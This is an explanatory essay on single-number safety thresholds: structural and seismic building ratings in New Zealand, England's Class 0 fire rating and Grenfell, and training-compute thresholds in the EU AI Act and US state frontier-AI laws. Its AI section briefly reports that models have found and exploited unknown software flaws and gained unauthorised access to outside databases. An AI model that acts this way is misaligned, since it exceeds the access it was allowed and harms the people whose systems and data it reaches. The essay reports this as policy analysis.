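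The NIST work doesn't prove that the original tower was safe. Park and colleagues lacked a complete set of blueprints, so they chose the member sizes themselves, and they modeled the tower standing alone in open terrain. They compared two wind directions and did not test the real bolts. Those bolts also lacked the usual safety factor in face winds, so the repairs may have been justified for a different reason from the one LeMessurier gave. ENR's *Author Details Citicorp Tower Design Error and the Race to Fix It*, a review of a recent book on the case, identifies the change from welds to bolts, and the fragmented process that allowed it, as the likely main problem. If so, Citicorp is weak evidence that the code's wind check missed a real danger, and better evidence that a designer can miss a change made during construction.

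### How codes learn from failures

Two famous cases are weak evidence of how well codes work in general. *Human Errors and Structural Reliability* describes the industry's record as excellent and the risk of dying because a structure fails in use as very low. Even the risk from unstrengthened panel blocks may have been smaller than the inquiry's estimate, which was a 2 percent chance of significant damage over a block's 60-year life. Verulam, in *Progressive collapse*, a contribution to a structural engineering journal, called this the inquiry's "fatal error" and estimated that about one block in 2,000 would collapse as Ronan Point did in that time.

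The inquiry's figure is equivalent to an annual risk of about 1 in 3,000, and Verulam's to about 1 in 120,000. Verulam's is close to the most common JCSS target, so if it is right, Ronan Point was mostly bad luck. But Britain had been building tall panel blocks only since 1958, and Greenwood expected engineers to appraise perhaps 200 of them. If there were about 200, they had at most 2,000 years of service between them by 1968. The chance of at least one such collapse by then was under 2 percent at Verulam's rate and up to about 50 percent at the inquiry's. The early collapse therefore favours the inquiry's figure, though less strongly than these percentages suggest, because the collapse is what prompted the calculation.

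The authorities acted quickly. They had the gas cut off in about 50 suspect blocks by August 1968, and the inquiry reported in October. Hansard (1984) sets out the advice that followed. Engineers were to appraise every panel block over six storeys and, where necessary, strengthen it in one of two ways. They could give the load another path to the ground in case a critical section of wall was lost, or they could make the structure strong and continuous enough to withstand a pressure of 5 pounds per square inch, or 2.5 where there was no gas supply. The Building Regulations also gained a section on progressive collapse, which required designers of buildings with five or more storeys to consider the event that the earlier rules had missed.

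This kind of learning is easiest when many structures are alike. A single collapse revealed a possible weakness in up to 200 blocks, and engineers could strengthen the others before a second explosion. It also helps when failures are impossible to hide, as when a London tower block lost a corner. Investigators also need to understand the physics. The inquiry could trace the collapse from panel to panel and say with some confidence that steel ties at the joints would have prevented it. Without that understanding, the government might have banned tall panel buildings or demanded thicker walls.

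The same process has been slow in fire safety. Coulson describes fires in a Yorkshire mill in 1956, a Liverpool department store in 1960 and an Essex hotel in 1969 that together killed 30 people. New fire rules for each kind of building came only afterwards. He concludes that people have to die, often in large numbers, before Parliament considers building safety legislation.

The ministry does not seem to have asked councils what their appraisals had found or what they had done about each block. Many councils strengthened their buildings only to the 2.5-pound level and left the gas off, as Newham, the local council, did at Ronan Point. That was enough only if no other explosive gas got into the flats. By 1984 the government had evidence that more tenants were using bottled-gas heaters despite repeated warnings, and consultants concluded that an explosion could still seriously damage Ronan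 Point.

The consultants also found gaps in the mortar and concrete in some of the joints between walls and floors. In 1968 Greenwood had told Parliament that the collapse came from the design, not from faulty workmanship. He may have been right about the collapse, but the workmanship was also bad. When contractors took the block down, an architect who had long distrusted it reported that "not a single joint was correct". The new rule had corrected what designers had to consider, but for 16 years people lived in the strengthened building without knowing how badly it had been built.

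The Citicorp repairs stayed secret until the press reported them in 1995, so for 17 years other engineers could not look for the same weakness in their own buildings or check LeMessurier's reasoning. The original wind-tunnel results were still confidential when Park and colleagues began their work, so they had to use data from a different model.

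## Single-number building ratings in New Zealand and England

Building codes mostly govern new buildings, so older buildings can remain below standard after a country tightens its code. New Zealand has frequent earthquakes and thousands of buildings that its current code would not allow. To sort them, engineers rate each building as a percentage of the new building standard, or %NBS. A building rated at 100 percent protects the lives of people in and around it to the minimum standard the code sets for a similar new building on the same site.

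### How a building gets its percentage

An engineer starts with the parts whose failure could kill someone, such as columns, floors, stairs and heavy cladding. The engineer then compares each part's probable strength with the load the code would require a new part to withstand. If a column could resist 40 units of sideways force where a new one would have to resist 100, it scores 40 percent.

The lowest score becomes the rating for the whole building, because a strong roof doesn't protect people from a falling wall and an average could obscure the weak part. But the rating then doesn't show how strong the other parts are or how bad the failure would be. MBIE's *Seismic Risk Guidance for Buildings* (2022), issued by the ministry that regulates building, notes that a column holds up other parts of the building, while a cladding panel carries only its own weight. Yet a building with a weak column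 and one with a weak panel can receive the same percentage. Like the factor of safety, the percentage also leaves out how uncertain the strength and the load are.

A building's rating also depends on its official importance level, because engineers judge a major hospital against stronger shaking than they do an office. The New Zealand loading standard sets the design shaking at about 1.3 times an ordinary building's for importance level 3, and 1.8 times for level 4. A building that scores 35 percent at level 3 would score roughly 25 percent if the same building were assessed at level 4.

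### The 34 and 67 percent lines

Under New Zealand law, a building is earthquake-prone if a moderate earthquake would probably exceed its capacity and its collapse would probably injure or kill people or damage other property. MBIE's *C1 General Issues*, part of the official assessment guidelines, treats this as a rating below 34 percent, or less than a third of the standard for new buildings. This is a trigger threshold, below which the owner must strengthen or demolish the building within 7.5 to 35 years, depending on its use and location, but people may go on using it in the meantime.

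The 67 percent line has no such legal force, but the New Zealand Society for Earthquake Engineering recommends it as the lowest acceptable rating, according to Engineering New Zealand's *Part C1 2024 public consultation draft* (2024). Some leases also contain %NBS requirements, and lenders and insurers have used the ratings to set their own minimum standards. A tenant who refuses any building rated below 67 percent is using that line as an acceptance limit.

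MBIE puts the yearly risk of dying in an earthquake at about 1 in 1,000,000 for someone in a new building and between 1 in 40,000 and 1 in 100,000 for someone in an earthquake-prone one. RNZ's *Better quake rating for Hutt Hospital's main block clears way for improvements* (2023) reports that the risk in a building rated 34 percent is about ten times that in one rated 100 percent. A 34 percent rating is just above the earthquake-prone threshold, so the owner has no duty to strengthen the building. But MBIE estimates the risk from driving at 1 in 20,000, twice the highest of these earthquake risks.

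### Hutt Hospital

Engineers rated the main building of Hutt Hospital, near Wellington, four times in twelve years:

| Assessment of the Heretaunga Block | What engineers found | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| 2011 | Looked mainly at the primary structure, under older guidelines | 43% |
| March 2022, draft | Seven kinds of part below 34%, including columns, beams, stairs and façade panel connections at 15% | 15% |
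| June 2022 | Only the concrete façade panels below 34% | 15% |
| December 2023 | The panels had an unusual type of connection, which engineers re-rated | 35% |

The first mistake was to rely too much on a passing rating. In May 2021 the local health board used the block's 2011 rating of 43 percent to persuade the city council that it was not earthquake-prone, according to RNZ's *Quake-prone Hutt Hospital block got council all-clear last year* (2022). The rating was ten years old and did not reflect what engineers had learned from the 2016 Kaikōura earthquake. It was also poor evidence about the façade, because the assessment had focused on the primary structure. The engineers were already worried about the block's weaknesses in 2011.

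After the draft rating of 15 percent, the board voted on 13 May 2022 to empty the block as soon as reasonably practicable, although the law would have allowed it 7.5 years to fix the building. The block held 210 beds, or 79 percent of the hospital's total. Hutt Valley District Health Board's *Heretaunga Building, Hutt Hospital, Board Decision of 13 May 2022* (2022) includes advice from Dave Brunsdon, an earthquake engineer working for the national health authorities. He considered the overall risk to occupants low for the next one to two years, and saw no engineering reason to stop using the block in the short term while the board looked for alternatives.

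The board's lawyers advised that its duties as an employer and health provider meant it would need compelling reasons to stay any longer than it took to leave safely. Brunsdon also expected services to move eventually, so he and the board disagreed mainly about urgency. The board acted partly to meet its legal responsibilities, and it could not work out how quickly to leave from a percentage that compares a building with a new one.

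The June assessment found that six of the seven types of building part now rated at least 34 percent. The building's overall rating stayed at 15 percent because the panels had not improved. RNZ's *Hutt Hospital* (2022) reported that health managers still thought leaving was right but decided they could take longer to do it. The block never closed. In December 2023 the council lifted the earthquake-prone notice after the rating rose to 35 percent, one point above the threshold.

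Organisations did not always plan to leave buildings with low ratings. 1News' *Hutt Hospital not only medical facility facing earthquake risk* (2022) listed boiler rooms and workshops at a neighbouring health board with a rating of 6 percent, and several blocks at Taranaki Base Hospital with 10 percent. According to the article, Hutt might be the only hospital moving all of a building's services. Staying may be sensible for a boiler room, where few people spend much time, but the contrast also suggests that organisations interpreted similar ratings very differently. The law firm MinterEllisonRuddWatts' *Should I stay or should I go now?* (2022) described high-profile moves out of low-rated buildings that year by several tenants outside the health service.

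### What the score does not predict

MBIE published its guidance in July 2022, two months after the Hutt vote. It describes %NBS as a relative measure that does not predict whether a building will fail or how safe it will be in a particular earthquake. The ministry needed a simple way to classify buildings under the law, and never intended the ratings to be used to decide whether people should stay in them. It advises owners to close a building only as a last resort, after considering which part is weak, how many people are near it, and how soon it can be fixed.

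One reason for caution is that short, sharp earthquakes are hardest on stiff, low buildings, while long, rolling ones are hardest on tall buildings. When the Kaikōura earthquake struck in 2016, Wellington had more than 700 earthquake-prone buildings, and very few of them were damaged. Statistics House, a modern office building, partially collapsed. MBIE attributes the survival of the older buildings to the nature of that earthquake, so their survival doesn't show that they would withstand a different one.

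The board at Hutt had to weigh the risk of earthquake deaths against the disruption of closing most of the hospital's beds. At MBIE's highest figure, a 1 in 40,000 chance of death a year, 210 people who were always in the block would suffer roughly one earthquake death every 190 years on average. There would be none for a long time and then perhaps many at once. The true risk could be higher, because a building rated at 15 percent may be worse than the typical earthquake-prone one. Closing the beds would disrupt care immediately and almost certainly, and patients who moved elsewhere would still face earthquakes there.

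### How much ratings differ

Two competent engineers can rate the same building differently. Engineering New Zealand, the engineers' professional body, says in *Reconciling differing seismic assessments* that assessments require significant professional judgement. It asks engineers whose results are far apart to work together on the difference.

The best figures compare ratings of the same buildings under different guidelines. For Engineering New Zealand's *C5 Evidence Project* (2021), engineers assessed 18 concrete buildings (only the floors in 12 of them) using both the official 2017 method and a revised chapter written after the Kaikōura earthquake. On average the results barely changed, but under the revised chapter two of the 18 fell below 34 percent and three rose above it. One building went from 35 to 25 percent and another from 30 to 50. Of the six buildings assessed in full, three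 also had a different weakest part under the revised chapter, so an owner could pay to strengthen the wrong part.

The project compared two methods on each building, so it did not measure how much different engineers' ratings of the same building vary. It did find that engineers interpreted some parts of the official method differently. To measure the variation, several engineers would need to rate the same building independently, using the same method. If their ratings typically differed by even a few points, a rating of 35 percent would be weak evidence that a building belonged above the threshold.

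For years the law required engineers to use the 2017 method to decide a building's legal status, while MBIE advised them to use the revised chapter when deciding whether people should stay in the building. A building could therefore have two current ratings. The ratings also stay tied to the earthquake hazard in the code on 1 July 2017, according to Scoop's *Technical specification for the design of new buildings out for public comment*. This is fair to owners, whose buildings would otherwise be rated against a changing standard, but the "new building standard" used in the ratings gradually becomes outdated.

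### The CTV building

In Christchurch, people relied on a different official status, a coloured placard that was not based on %NBS. After the earthquake of 4 September 2010, inspectors checked buildings across the city for damage. A green placard meant that they had found no reason to restrict entry. They checked whether the earthquake had visibly weakened the building, whereas a %NBS assessment compares its strength with that of a new one. A badly designed building can survive a moderate earthquake undamaged and receive a green placard.

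The six-storey Canterbury Television (CTV) building received a green placard, which allowed its continued use, after the September 2010 earthquake. On 22 February 2011 another earthquake brought it down, killing 115 people. The Canterbury Earthquakes Royal Commission found that the building's 1986 design did not meet the rules of the time and that the council should not have given it a permit. None of the three council officials who carried out the more thorough of the September inspections was an engineer. The building's manager later hired an engineer, who looked for damage but did not see the structural drawings.

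The placard was accurate about visible damage, but some people took it to mean the building was safe, even though the check could not have revealed the faulty design. The permit was the more serious failure, because design approval was supposed to catch such faults. New Zealand has since replaced the green placard with a white one, which looks less like a promise of safety.

A building's age could also be falsely reassuring. MBIE's *Initial Seismic Assessment* (2017) says that buildings designed to codes from 1976 onwards are unlikely to be earthquake-prone, but warns that some have weaknesses that could make them fail suddenly in shaking below the current design level. The CTV building had such a weakness, as many of its columns could not bend far without breaking.

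### Replacing the percentage

The Royal Commission's report led to a 2016 law that set up the national system of ratings, notices and deadlines. The government ordered a review of the system in April 2024. MBIE's *Earthquake-prone building system and seismic risk management review* (2025) credits the system with about 1,500 repaired buildings and more consistency between councils. But it finds that ratings depend heavily on engineers' assumptions, that people misunderstand them, and that owners and tenants sometimes respond out of proportion to the risk when they vacate or strengthen buildings.

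Cost mattered at least as much as these flaws. Nearly all of the 77 public submissions included complaints about the cost to owners. Consultants estimated that requiring work only on high-risk concrete and unreinforced masonry (brick or stone without steel) would save owners NZ$5.3 billion across six places, with a better ratio of benefits to costs than the existing rules. They assumed that every owner would otherwise obey the existing rules, which MBIE thought unlikely, so the real saving would probably be smaller. The review recommended this approach, which does not need %NBS, but suggested looking for a better measure of the risk to life.

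The government announced the change on 29 September 2025. The minister, Chris Penk, argued in the National Party's *Earthquake-prone building system refocused* (2025) that owners who could not afford repairs were leaving buildings empty, and that the empty buildings became derelict and more dangerous to passers-by. A bill to remove the ratings passed its first reading in December. Parliament passed it unanimously on 18 September 2026, according to Xinhua's *New Zealand reforms earthquake-prone building rules* (2026), and it became law a week later.

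New seismic zones took effect on 26 September 2026 and removed Auckland, the Chatham Islands and the upper North Island from the system. From 1 July 2027, when the other changes start, only unreinforced masonry buildings and tall buildings of heavy materials in medium and high seismic zones can count as earthquake-prone, as Mondaq's *Four Reforms Reshaping The New Zealand Property Law Landscape* (2026) explains. Owners, who previously had to raise the whole building to 34 percent, may instead have to secure a façade or strengthen particular weak parts. Following the building rules on earthquakes will also satisfy health and safety law, which should ease the pressure that the Hutt board felt.

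The New Zealand Government expects about half of the buildings now labelled earthquake-prone to leave the system without being strengthened first (*Govt delivers earthquake-prone building reforms*, 2026). Many may never have deserved the label, particularly in places where strong earthquakes are rare, but a buyer could easily take its removal as a sign that the building is safe. The new system still has dividing lines, now based on location, material and height. These are easier to check than an engineer's percentage and harder to dispute, but they give even less information about a particular building. Councils keep the power to identify serious risks that the categories miss.

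The percentage may also outlast the law that created it. Contracts that require a higher rating than the law did may remain enforceable, and lenders and insurers may be slow to stop using a number they know.

### Class 0 in England

England's Class 0 rated the surface of a building product. It appeared in Approved Document B, the government's guidance on meeting the fire safety rules. A product could reach Class 0 if it consisted entirely of materials that barely burn, or if it passed two small laboratory tests:

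| Test | Method | Limit for Class 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Surface spread of flame (British Standard 476, part 7) | The laboratory places a strip 885 mm long at right angles to a radiant heater for 10 minutes | Flame spreads no more than 165 mm |
| Fire propagation (British Standard 476, part 6) | The laboratory heats a sample 225 mm square in a small furnace for 20 minutes | An index of at most 12 in total and at most 6 for the first three minutes |

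The fire propagation index compares the product with a board that doesn't burn. At set times, the laboratory records how much hotter the furnace's exhaust gases are with the product inside, then adds up the differences:

index = sum of (temperature with product − temperature with board) / (10 × minutes elapsed)

Dividing by the time gives early heat much more weight. An extra 10°C adds 2 points after half a minute but only 0.05 after 20 minutes. This weighting suits the wall and ceiling linings for which the class was intended, because people need the first few minutes to escape down a corridor.

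Fire on the outside of a tower is a different danger. It can burn for hours, get behind the panels through gaps around windows, and climb the cavity between the panels and the wall. A panel with a plastic core between two thin aluminium sheets may do well in the small tests because the metal keeps the flame away from the plastic. But on a building, the panel has cut edges and joints, and heat can melt the core out.

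Approved Document B accepted Class 0 for the outer surfaces of walls more than 18 metres above the ground. A designer could in good faith read this as approving a plastic-cored panel with a Class 0 surface. The guidance had a separate rule that insulation and "filler material" in tall buildings should be of limited combustibility, a much stricter test. After the Grenfell fire, the government argued that "filler" included a panel's core, but many people in the industry had not read it that way.

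### Grenfell Tower

Grenfell Tower was a 24-storey block of flats in west London. During a refurbishment that finished in 2016, contractors covered it with aluminium panels that had a core of polyethylene, a plastic that burns easily. In June 2017, a fire that began in a kitchen spread up and around the tower through this cladding and killed 72 people. The public inquiry ruled in its first report that the cladding did not comply with the building regulations, according to Inside Housing's *Grenfell Inquiry*. The regulations required external walls to resist the spread of fire adequately, and Class 0 was only part of the guidance on how to do this, so meeting it did not guarantee compliance, let alone safety.

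The Grenfell Tower Inquiry's *Phase 2 Report*, published in September 2024, blames the government for leaving Class 0 in the guidance long after it had reason to know the class was unsuitable for cladding. In a large-scale test for the government in 2001, panels with a polyethylene core burned violently. The government did not publish the results or tighten the guidance, and Class 0 stayed in it until after the fire. In 2018 the government banned combustible materials from the outer walls of new blocks of flats over 18 metres.

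The inquiry also found that each company on the refurbishment had assumed that someone else was responsible for checking that the cladding was safe. Relying on others in this way can be honest, but the inquiry did not excuse it, because professionals working on a residential tower should have understood the materials and the guidance. There was similar reliance in the approvals of the Boeing 787 battery, where each organisation relied on the one before.

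The manufacturers' conduct, by contrast, was what the inquiry called systematic dishonesty. Arconic, which made the panels, had test results from 2005 showing that they burned far worse when folded into boxes, as they later were at Grenfell, than when riveted flat. It concealed this from the body that certified the panels in Britain. The certificate stated that the panels could be regarded as having a Class 0 surface, so even a careful buyer who checked it would have been misled.

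It is hard to say how much the poor measure contributed to the disaster and how much the dishonesty did. If Arconic had disclosed its results, some buyers would probably have refused the panels whatever their class. But even with honest manufacturers, a surface rating would still have satisfied the guidance, although the danger lay mostly in the core and in how the wall was put together.

A better test would not have been enough either, because England already had one. In that test, a laboratory builds a full-size section of wall about nine metres high and lights a fire at its base. The inquiry found that Celotex, which made most of the insulation at Grenfell, had secretly added fire-resistant boards to its test wall. Kingspan, whose insulation was also on the tower, for years used a 2005 test of one particular wall to sell its product for tall buildings in general, even after changing how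 it made the product.

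## Training-compute thresholds in AI law

AI laws set thresholds for the amount of arithmetic a developer uses to train a model. This number is available earlier than a building's rating or a panel's test results, which come after the building or panel is made. Nobody gets a certificate for staying below the threshold, but confusion like that around Class 0 could still arise, because models below it get much less scrutiny and developers keep finding ways to build more capable models with the same compute.

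### What the laws require

The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has "high impact capabilities" if training it took more than 10^25 floating-point operations. Under the European Commission's *Article 51*, a model with such capabilities counts as a model with systemic risk. Its provider then has to evaluate the model, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026, gives August 2025 as the start date for these rules and August 2026 as the start date for their enforcement.

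A provider can dispute the presumption of systemic risk. Under the European Commission's *Article 52*, it must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the compute threshold or learning that it will. With the notification, it may argue that the model, exceptionally, poses no systemic risk because of its specific characteristics. The argument must be based on the model's capabilities, according to Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025). If the Commission rejects the argument, the model keeps its systemic-risk classification.

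The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as having systemic risk if its capabilities or impact are equivalent. It may act on its own initiative or after an alert from a scientific panel. The provider can ask for a reassessment after six months, but only with new reasons. The Commission must publish a list of models with systemic risk and keep it up to date.

The first American threshold was ten times higher. President Biden's Executive Order 14110, of October 2023, required developers to report to the government on models trained with more than 10^26 operations, including the results of red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model do harm. President Trump revoked the order on his first day in office in January 2025 (Pistillo, Van Arsdale and colleagues, *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*). Probably no model had crossed the threshold by then. *Defending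 Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (Pistillo and Villalobos, 2025) used a database kept by the research group Epoch AI and found no known model above 10^26 at the end of 2024, and about 20 above 10^25.

California, New York and Illinois have since adopted 10^26 for what they call frontier models, the most advanced ones:

| Law | Training compute | Further condition for the heaviest duties | Dates |
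|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | More than 10^25 | None | Applies since August 2025, enforceable since August 2026 |
| US Executive Order 14110 | More than 10^26 | None | October 2023 to January 2025 |
| California, SB 53 | More than 10^26 | Yearly revenue above $500 million | In force since 1 January 2026 |
| New York, RAISE Act | More than 10^26 | As signed in 2025, more than $100 million spent on compute; since amended | Due to take effect in January 2027 |
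| Illinois, SB 315 | More than 10^26 | Yearly revenue above $500 million | A few duties from 1 January 2027, most from 1 January 2028 |

In California, every developer above the compute threshold must publish a transparency report and report safety incidents. Only those that also pass the revenue test must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, according to National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026). Revenue is a proxy for a company's ability to pay for compliance, so a start-up with $400 million in revenue and a very dangerous model would have lighter duties than a large company with a harmless one.

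Illinois also requires a yearly outside audit of large developers' safety practices, which National Law Review's *Illinois Raises the Bar for Frontier AI Governance* describes as a first among the states. New York's original act had an unusual clause on distillation, in which a developer trains a smaller model on a larger one's output. A&O Shearman's *New York Enacts Responsible AI Safety And Education Act* (2026) explains that a model distilled from a frontier model would also count as a frontier model if the compute cost more than $5 million. New York amended the act in 2026 to align it more closely with California's, so this account of the distillation clause and the $100 million condition covers only the original version.

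The United States still has no comprehensive federal AI law. Morrison Foerster's *States Build Regulatory Interoperability into Frontier AI Laws* (2026) reports that all three state acts let developers meet some duties by following substantially equivalent federal standards. A Trump administration order on a voluntary scheme for frontier models sets no compute threshold and leaves the choice to the director of the National Security Agency, according to Mondaq's *Illinois Imposes Transparency And Safety Obligations On Frontier AI Systems*.

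### Estimating training compute

Outsiders can estimate a model's training compute from its number of parameters (the adjustable values inside it) and the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in its training data:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

For each token, the model performs about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. Calculating how to adjust the parameters then takes about four more operations per parameter. Some models use only some of their parameters for each token, and for those models the formula uses that smaller number rather than the total.

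| Parameters | Training tokens | Estimated compute | Above 10^25? | Above 10^26? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70 billion | 15 trillion | 6.3 × 10^24 | No | No |
| 70 billion | 24 trillion | 1.01 × 10^25 | Just | No |
| 400 billion | 15 trillion | 3.6 × 10^25 | Yes | No |
| 1.2 trillion | 15 trillion | 1.08 × 10^26 | Yes | Yes |

The third row is close to a real model, Meta's Llama 3 405B. The German article *GPAI Sicherheitsstandards* reports that the Austrian regulator RTR put its training compute at about 3.8 × 10^25. Meta therefore has the extra European duties, but the model is well below the American states' threshold.

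There is no standard method for measuring training compute. Heim and Koessler thought in 2024 that the details were not critical, because the compute used in the largest training runs was growing about fourfold a year. At that rate, the largest runs grow from the European threshold to the American one in about 20 months, so a measurement error of a few percent hardly matters for them. Such an error matters more to a smaller developer whose model is close to a threshold.

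The larger question is which compute to count. One of the AI Act's recitals, which guide interpretation of the law, counts all compute meant to improve the model before release, including fine-tuning (further training on selected examples) and generating synthetic training data. Heim and Koessler would count only pre-training, the main training run. They argue that the known relationship between compute and performance is based on pre-training, that fine-tuning usually adds only about 1 percent to the total (the largest addition they knew of was about 14 percent), and that other companies may fine-tune the same model many times.

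Whether fine-tuning compute counts can decide a model's legal status. Suppose a provider uses 9 × 10^24 operations for pre-training and 1.2 × 10^24 for fine-tuning. The model exceeds the European threshold only if both count.

### A filter that certifies nothing

Heim and Koessler defend compute as an initial filter. A regulator would use it to choose which models to examine, then use tests of those models to decide which safeguards to require. Their proposal would also let a regulator impose some safeguards based on compute alone as a precaution, provided that developers can remove them later if they prove unnecessary.

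They accept that risk estimates and capability tests are better proxies than compute. Much of their case for compute is about timing, because a developer can estimate it before there is a model to test, as the California working group also noted. The company that rents out the processors can verify the figure without learning how the model works. High compute is also expensive, so a compute threshold mostly spares small companies and university researchers.

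Pistillo and colleagues reach a similar view and call the threshold "a filter and a trigger for further scrutiny". They add that the law should include a way to update the number. Heim is also a co-author of their paper, so it isn't independent support.

The main practical argument for compute thresholds is that without them, regulators would have to test far too many models. Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril*, from autumn 2024, points out that critics who want to measure dangerous capabilities directly still need a way to choose which models to measure. Running expensive tests on every new model would hurt start-ups most. The article proposes testing every model above the threshold and restricting only those with worrying results.

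Suppose developers release 1,000 models, of which 10 are dangerous, and 30 models exceed the compute threshold, including nine of the dangerous ones. If the tests work, the regulator finds nine of the ten dangerous models by testing 30 models instead of 1,000. The threshold is very useful here even though 21 of the 30 models tested are harmless. Testing those 21 costs their developers some money and causes some delay.

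A buyer who picks one of the other 970 models has about a 1 in 1,000 chance of getting the remaining dangerous one, compared with a 1 in 100 chance of getting a dangerous model when picking from all of them. In this example, being below the threshold is evidence of safety, even though nobody has tested the model. But the strength of that evidence depends on how closely compute is linked to danger.

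### What people may conclude about a model below the line

The AI Act doesn't class a model as safe just because its training compute is below 10^25 floating-point operations. *ChatGPT Didn't Break the AI Act. It Showed Why Adaptive Regulation Matters* (Uuk, 2026) lists duties for every general-purpose provider, including technical documentation, information for companies that build on the model, a copyright policy and a summary of the training data. Providers of open-source models have only the last two. The duties to evaluate the model, try to break it and report serious incidents apply only to models classed as having systemic risk, so regulators learn less about models below the threshold.

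Some features of the law could still encourage people to read too much into a model's status. The Commission's public list is meant to identify models with systemic risk, but a buyer could take a model's absence from it as a sign of safety. The flood maps marked where insurance was compulsory, and some people similarly concluded that everyone else was safe. "Systemic risk" is also a much more alarming label than "above 10^25 operations", so its absence is more reassuring.

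A successful rebuttal could be even more reassuring. If a provider persuades the Commission that a model above the compute threshold poses no systemic risk, it can quote customers something close to an official finding of safety. That finding might be well founded, because it would rest on the model's capabilities rather than its compute. But it would have the same weakness as levee accreditation if buyers saw the result without the evidence and conditions behind it.

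Pistillo and colleagues suggest that courts might also use training compute as an indication of whether a developer could have foreseen a harm. A high figure would then count against the developer, which seems reasonable, but a low figure might count in its favour, even though the threshold's defenders never claimed that low compute shows a model is harmless.

Critics have mostly complained instead that regulators who focus on compute will neglect small systems. Van der Geest (2025), in *Bigger Might Not Be Better*, describes a risk-profiling algorithm that the Dutch tax agency used to look for benefits fraud. It needed little computing power, but it discriminated against minorities and people on low incomes and led to unjust debt collection, family separations and suicides.

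This is a strong argument against using compute as the only test of risk, but the laws' defenders don't propose that. Transformer concedes that compute thresholds are poorly suited to problems such as racial bias, and Heim and Koessler want most AI rules to apply regardless of compute. The AI Act has separate rules for high-risk uses, such as screening job applicants. After a 2026 change to the Act, however, the first of these rules apply only from December 2027 and the rest from August 2028, according to European Parliament Research. The EU will therefore have had special duties for very large models for over two years before the full rules for risky uses of small ones apply.

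The Dutch case also doesn't show false assurance from a compute threshold, since nobody used the algorithm on the grounds that it fell below one. Van der Geest gives no example of a regulator, buyer or developer who assumed a model was safe for that reason. Her argument doesn't depend on one, because neglect can do as much harm as misplaced confidence. Direct evidence of false assurance would be, for example, a hospital that skipped its own checks because a model was missing from the Commission's list, or an insurer that charged less for models below 10^25. Researchers could also survey buyers about what they think a model's status means and whether it changes what they test.

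### How the meaning of 10^25 drifts

Developers keep finding ways to reach the same level of ability with less compute, using better algorithms, data and model designs. Estimates of how fast this happens vary widely, and the differences compound. The table starts with a capability that takes 10^25 operations to train today:

| Years from now | Compute needed if it falls threefold a year | Compute needed if it falls sixfold a year |
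|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10^25 | 10^25 |
| 1 | 3.3 × 10^24 | 1.7 × 10^24 |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10^24 | 2.8 × 10^23 |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10^23 | 4.6 × 10^22 |

At the slower rate, a developer could match today's 10^25 model after about five months with 6.3 × 10^24 operations, the compute of the 70-billion-parameter model above. At the faster rate, the compute needed falls below 10^23 within three years. According to *GPAI Sicherheitsstandards*, the EU begins to treat a model as general-purpose at roughly 10^23 operations, so by then a model with the same abilities might not be subject to even the baseline duties.

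In the imaginary example of 1,000 models, suppose cheaper training makes 50 more of the 970 models below the line dangerous. A buyer who picks one of the 970 then has about a 1 in 20 chance of getting a dangerous model, up from 1 in 1,000, although the line hasn't moved. A levee's protection can also decline while its certificate stays the same, but rivers rarely change this fast.

In *Compute Thresholds are Ineffective*, an early 2024 essay for his newsletter Hyperdimensional, the policy analyst Dean Ball based his case mainly on drift. He cited a Cohere model that outperformed the original GPT-4 about a year later with roughly an eighteenth of the parameters. This is limited evidence about training compute, which also depends on the amount of data, and OpenAI has not published GPT-4's size. The direction of change is not in dispute, however. Heim and Koessler agree that a given amount of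 compute will come to represent more capability, but they expect the change to be gradual.

Whether drift is dangerous depends on what the older large models could do. In 2024, *Transformer* wrote that GPT-4 was unable to design bioweapons. If that was right, it mattered little that small developers would soon match GPT-4. But *Trust but Verify* (2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, notes that models have since found and exploited unknown software flaws and gained unauthorised access to outside databases.

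Suppose a model with such abilities takes 10^27 operations to train. After about two years at the slower rate, or 15 months at the faster one, a developer could build an equally capable model with less than 10^26 operations and so stay below the threshold in all three states. Society may have adapted by then, for instance by fixing the flaws that such models can find. Heim and Koessler include this kind of adaptation among the reasons the same capability might become less risky over time.

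### Capability that the count misses

Training compute can also understate what a model can do at release. Sara Hooker's *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024), as quoted by Pistillo and Villalobos, objects that many large improvements are "completely ignored by compute thresholds since they don't contribute to training FLOP". Heim and Koessler reply that she misjudges what the thresholds are for and misdescribes the laws that use them. Their reply is fair if she means that compute alone should not determine which safeguards a model needs, but it doesn't address cases where the compute filter misses a dangerous model.

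Pistillo and Villalobos, who support compute thresholds, examine four techniques that could create such gaps and estimate how much each can achieve:

| Technique | What the developer does | Estimated effect |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | Trains an existing model further | A performance gain of about 2 percent once fine-tuning reaches 14.4 percent of the original compute |
| Model reuse, including distillation | Uses one model to help train another | Up to about 10 times less training compute |
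| Model expansion | Enlarges a trained model and continues training | 20 to 76 percent less training compute |
| More compute at use | Lets the model do more work on each answer | About 100 times less training compute, for 100 to 1,000 times more compute per answer |

The figures are rough because they come from experiments that weren't designed to measure these savings. Fine-tuning also produces much larger gains on narrow tasks such as mathematics than its average effect suggests.

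By these estimates, a model trained with 10^24 operations could match one trained with 10^26 if it used 100 to 1,000 times as much compute for each answer. A company with millions of users could rarely afford that, but someone with a few very important questions might, including a criminal trying to break into a bank. Neither the AI Act nor the revoked American order counts the compute a model uses to answer questions.

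The case for ignoring training after pre-training rested partly on the claim that it used little compute. This was a reasonable description in 2024, but developers have since relied much more on reinforcement learning, in which they reward a model for good answers, to improve how models reason. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI used less training compute for GPT-5 than for GPT-4.5, an older and weaker model, so a regulator who ranked the two by compute would have placed the weaker model higher.

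Both models could be far above 10^25, so the European rules could still cover GPT-5. A filter works if it catches the right models, even if it ranks them in the wrong order. The estimate is better evidence against finer uses of compute, such as setting stricter duties at 10^26 and still stricter ones at 10^27.

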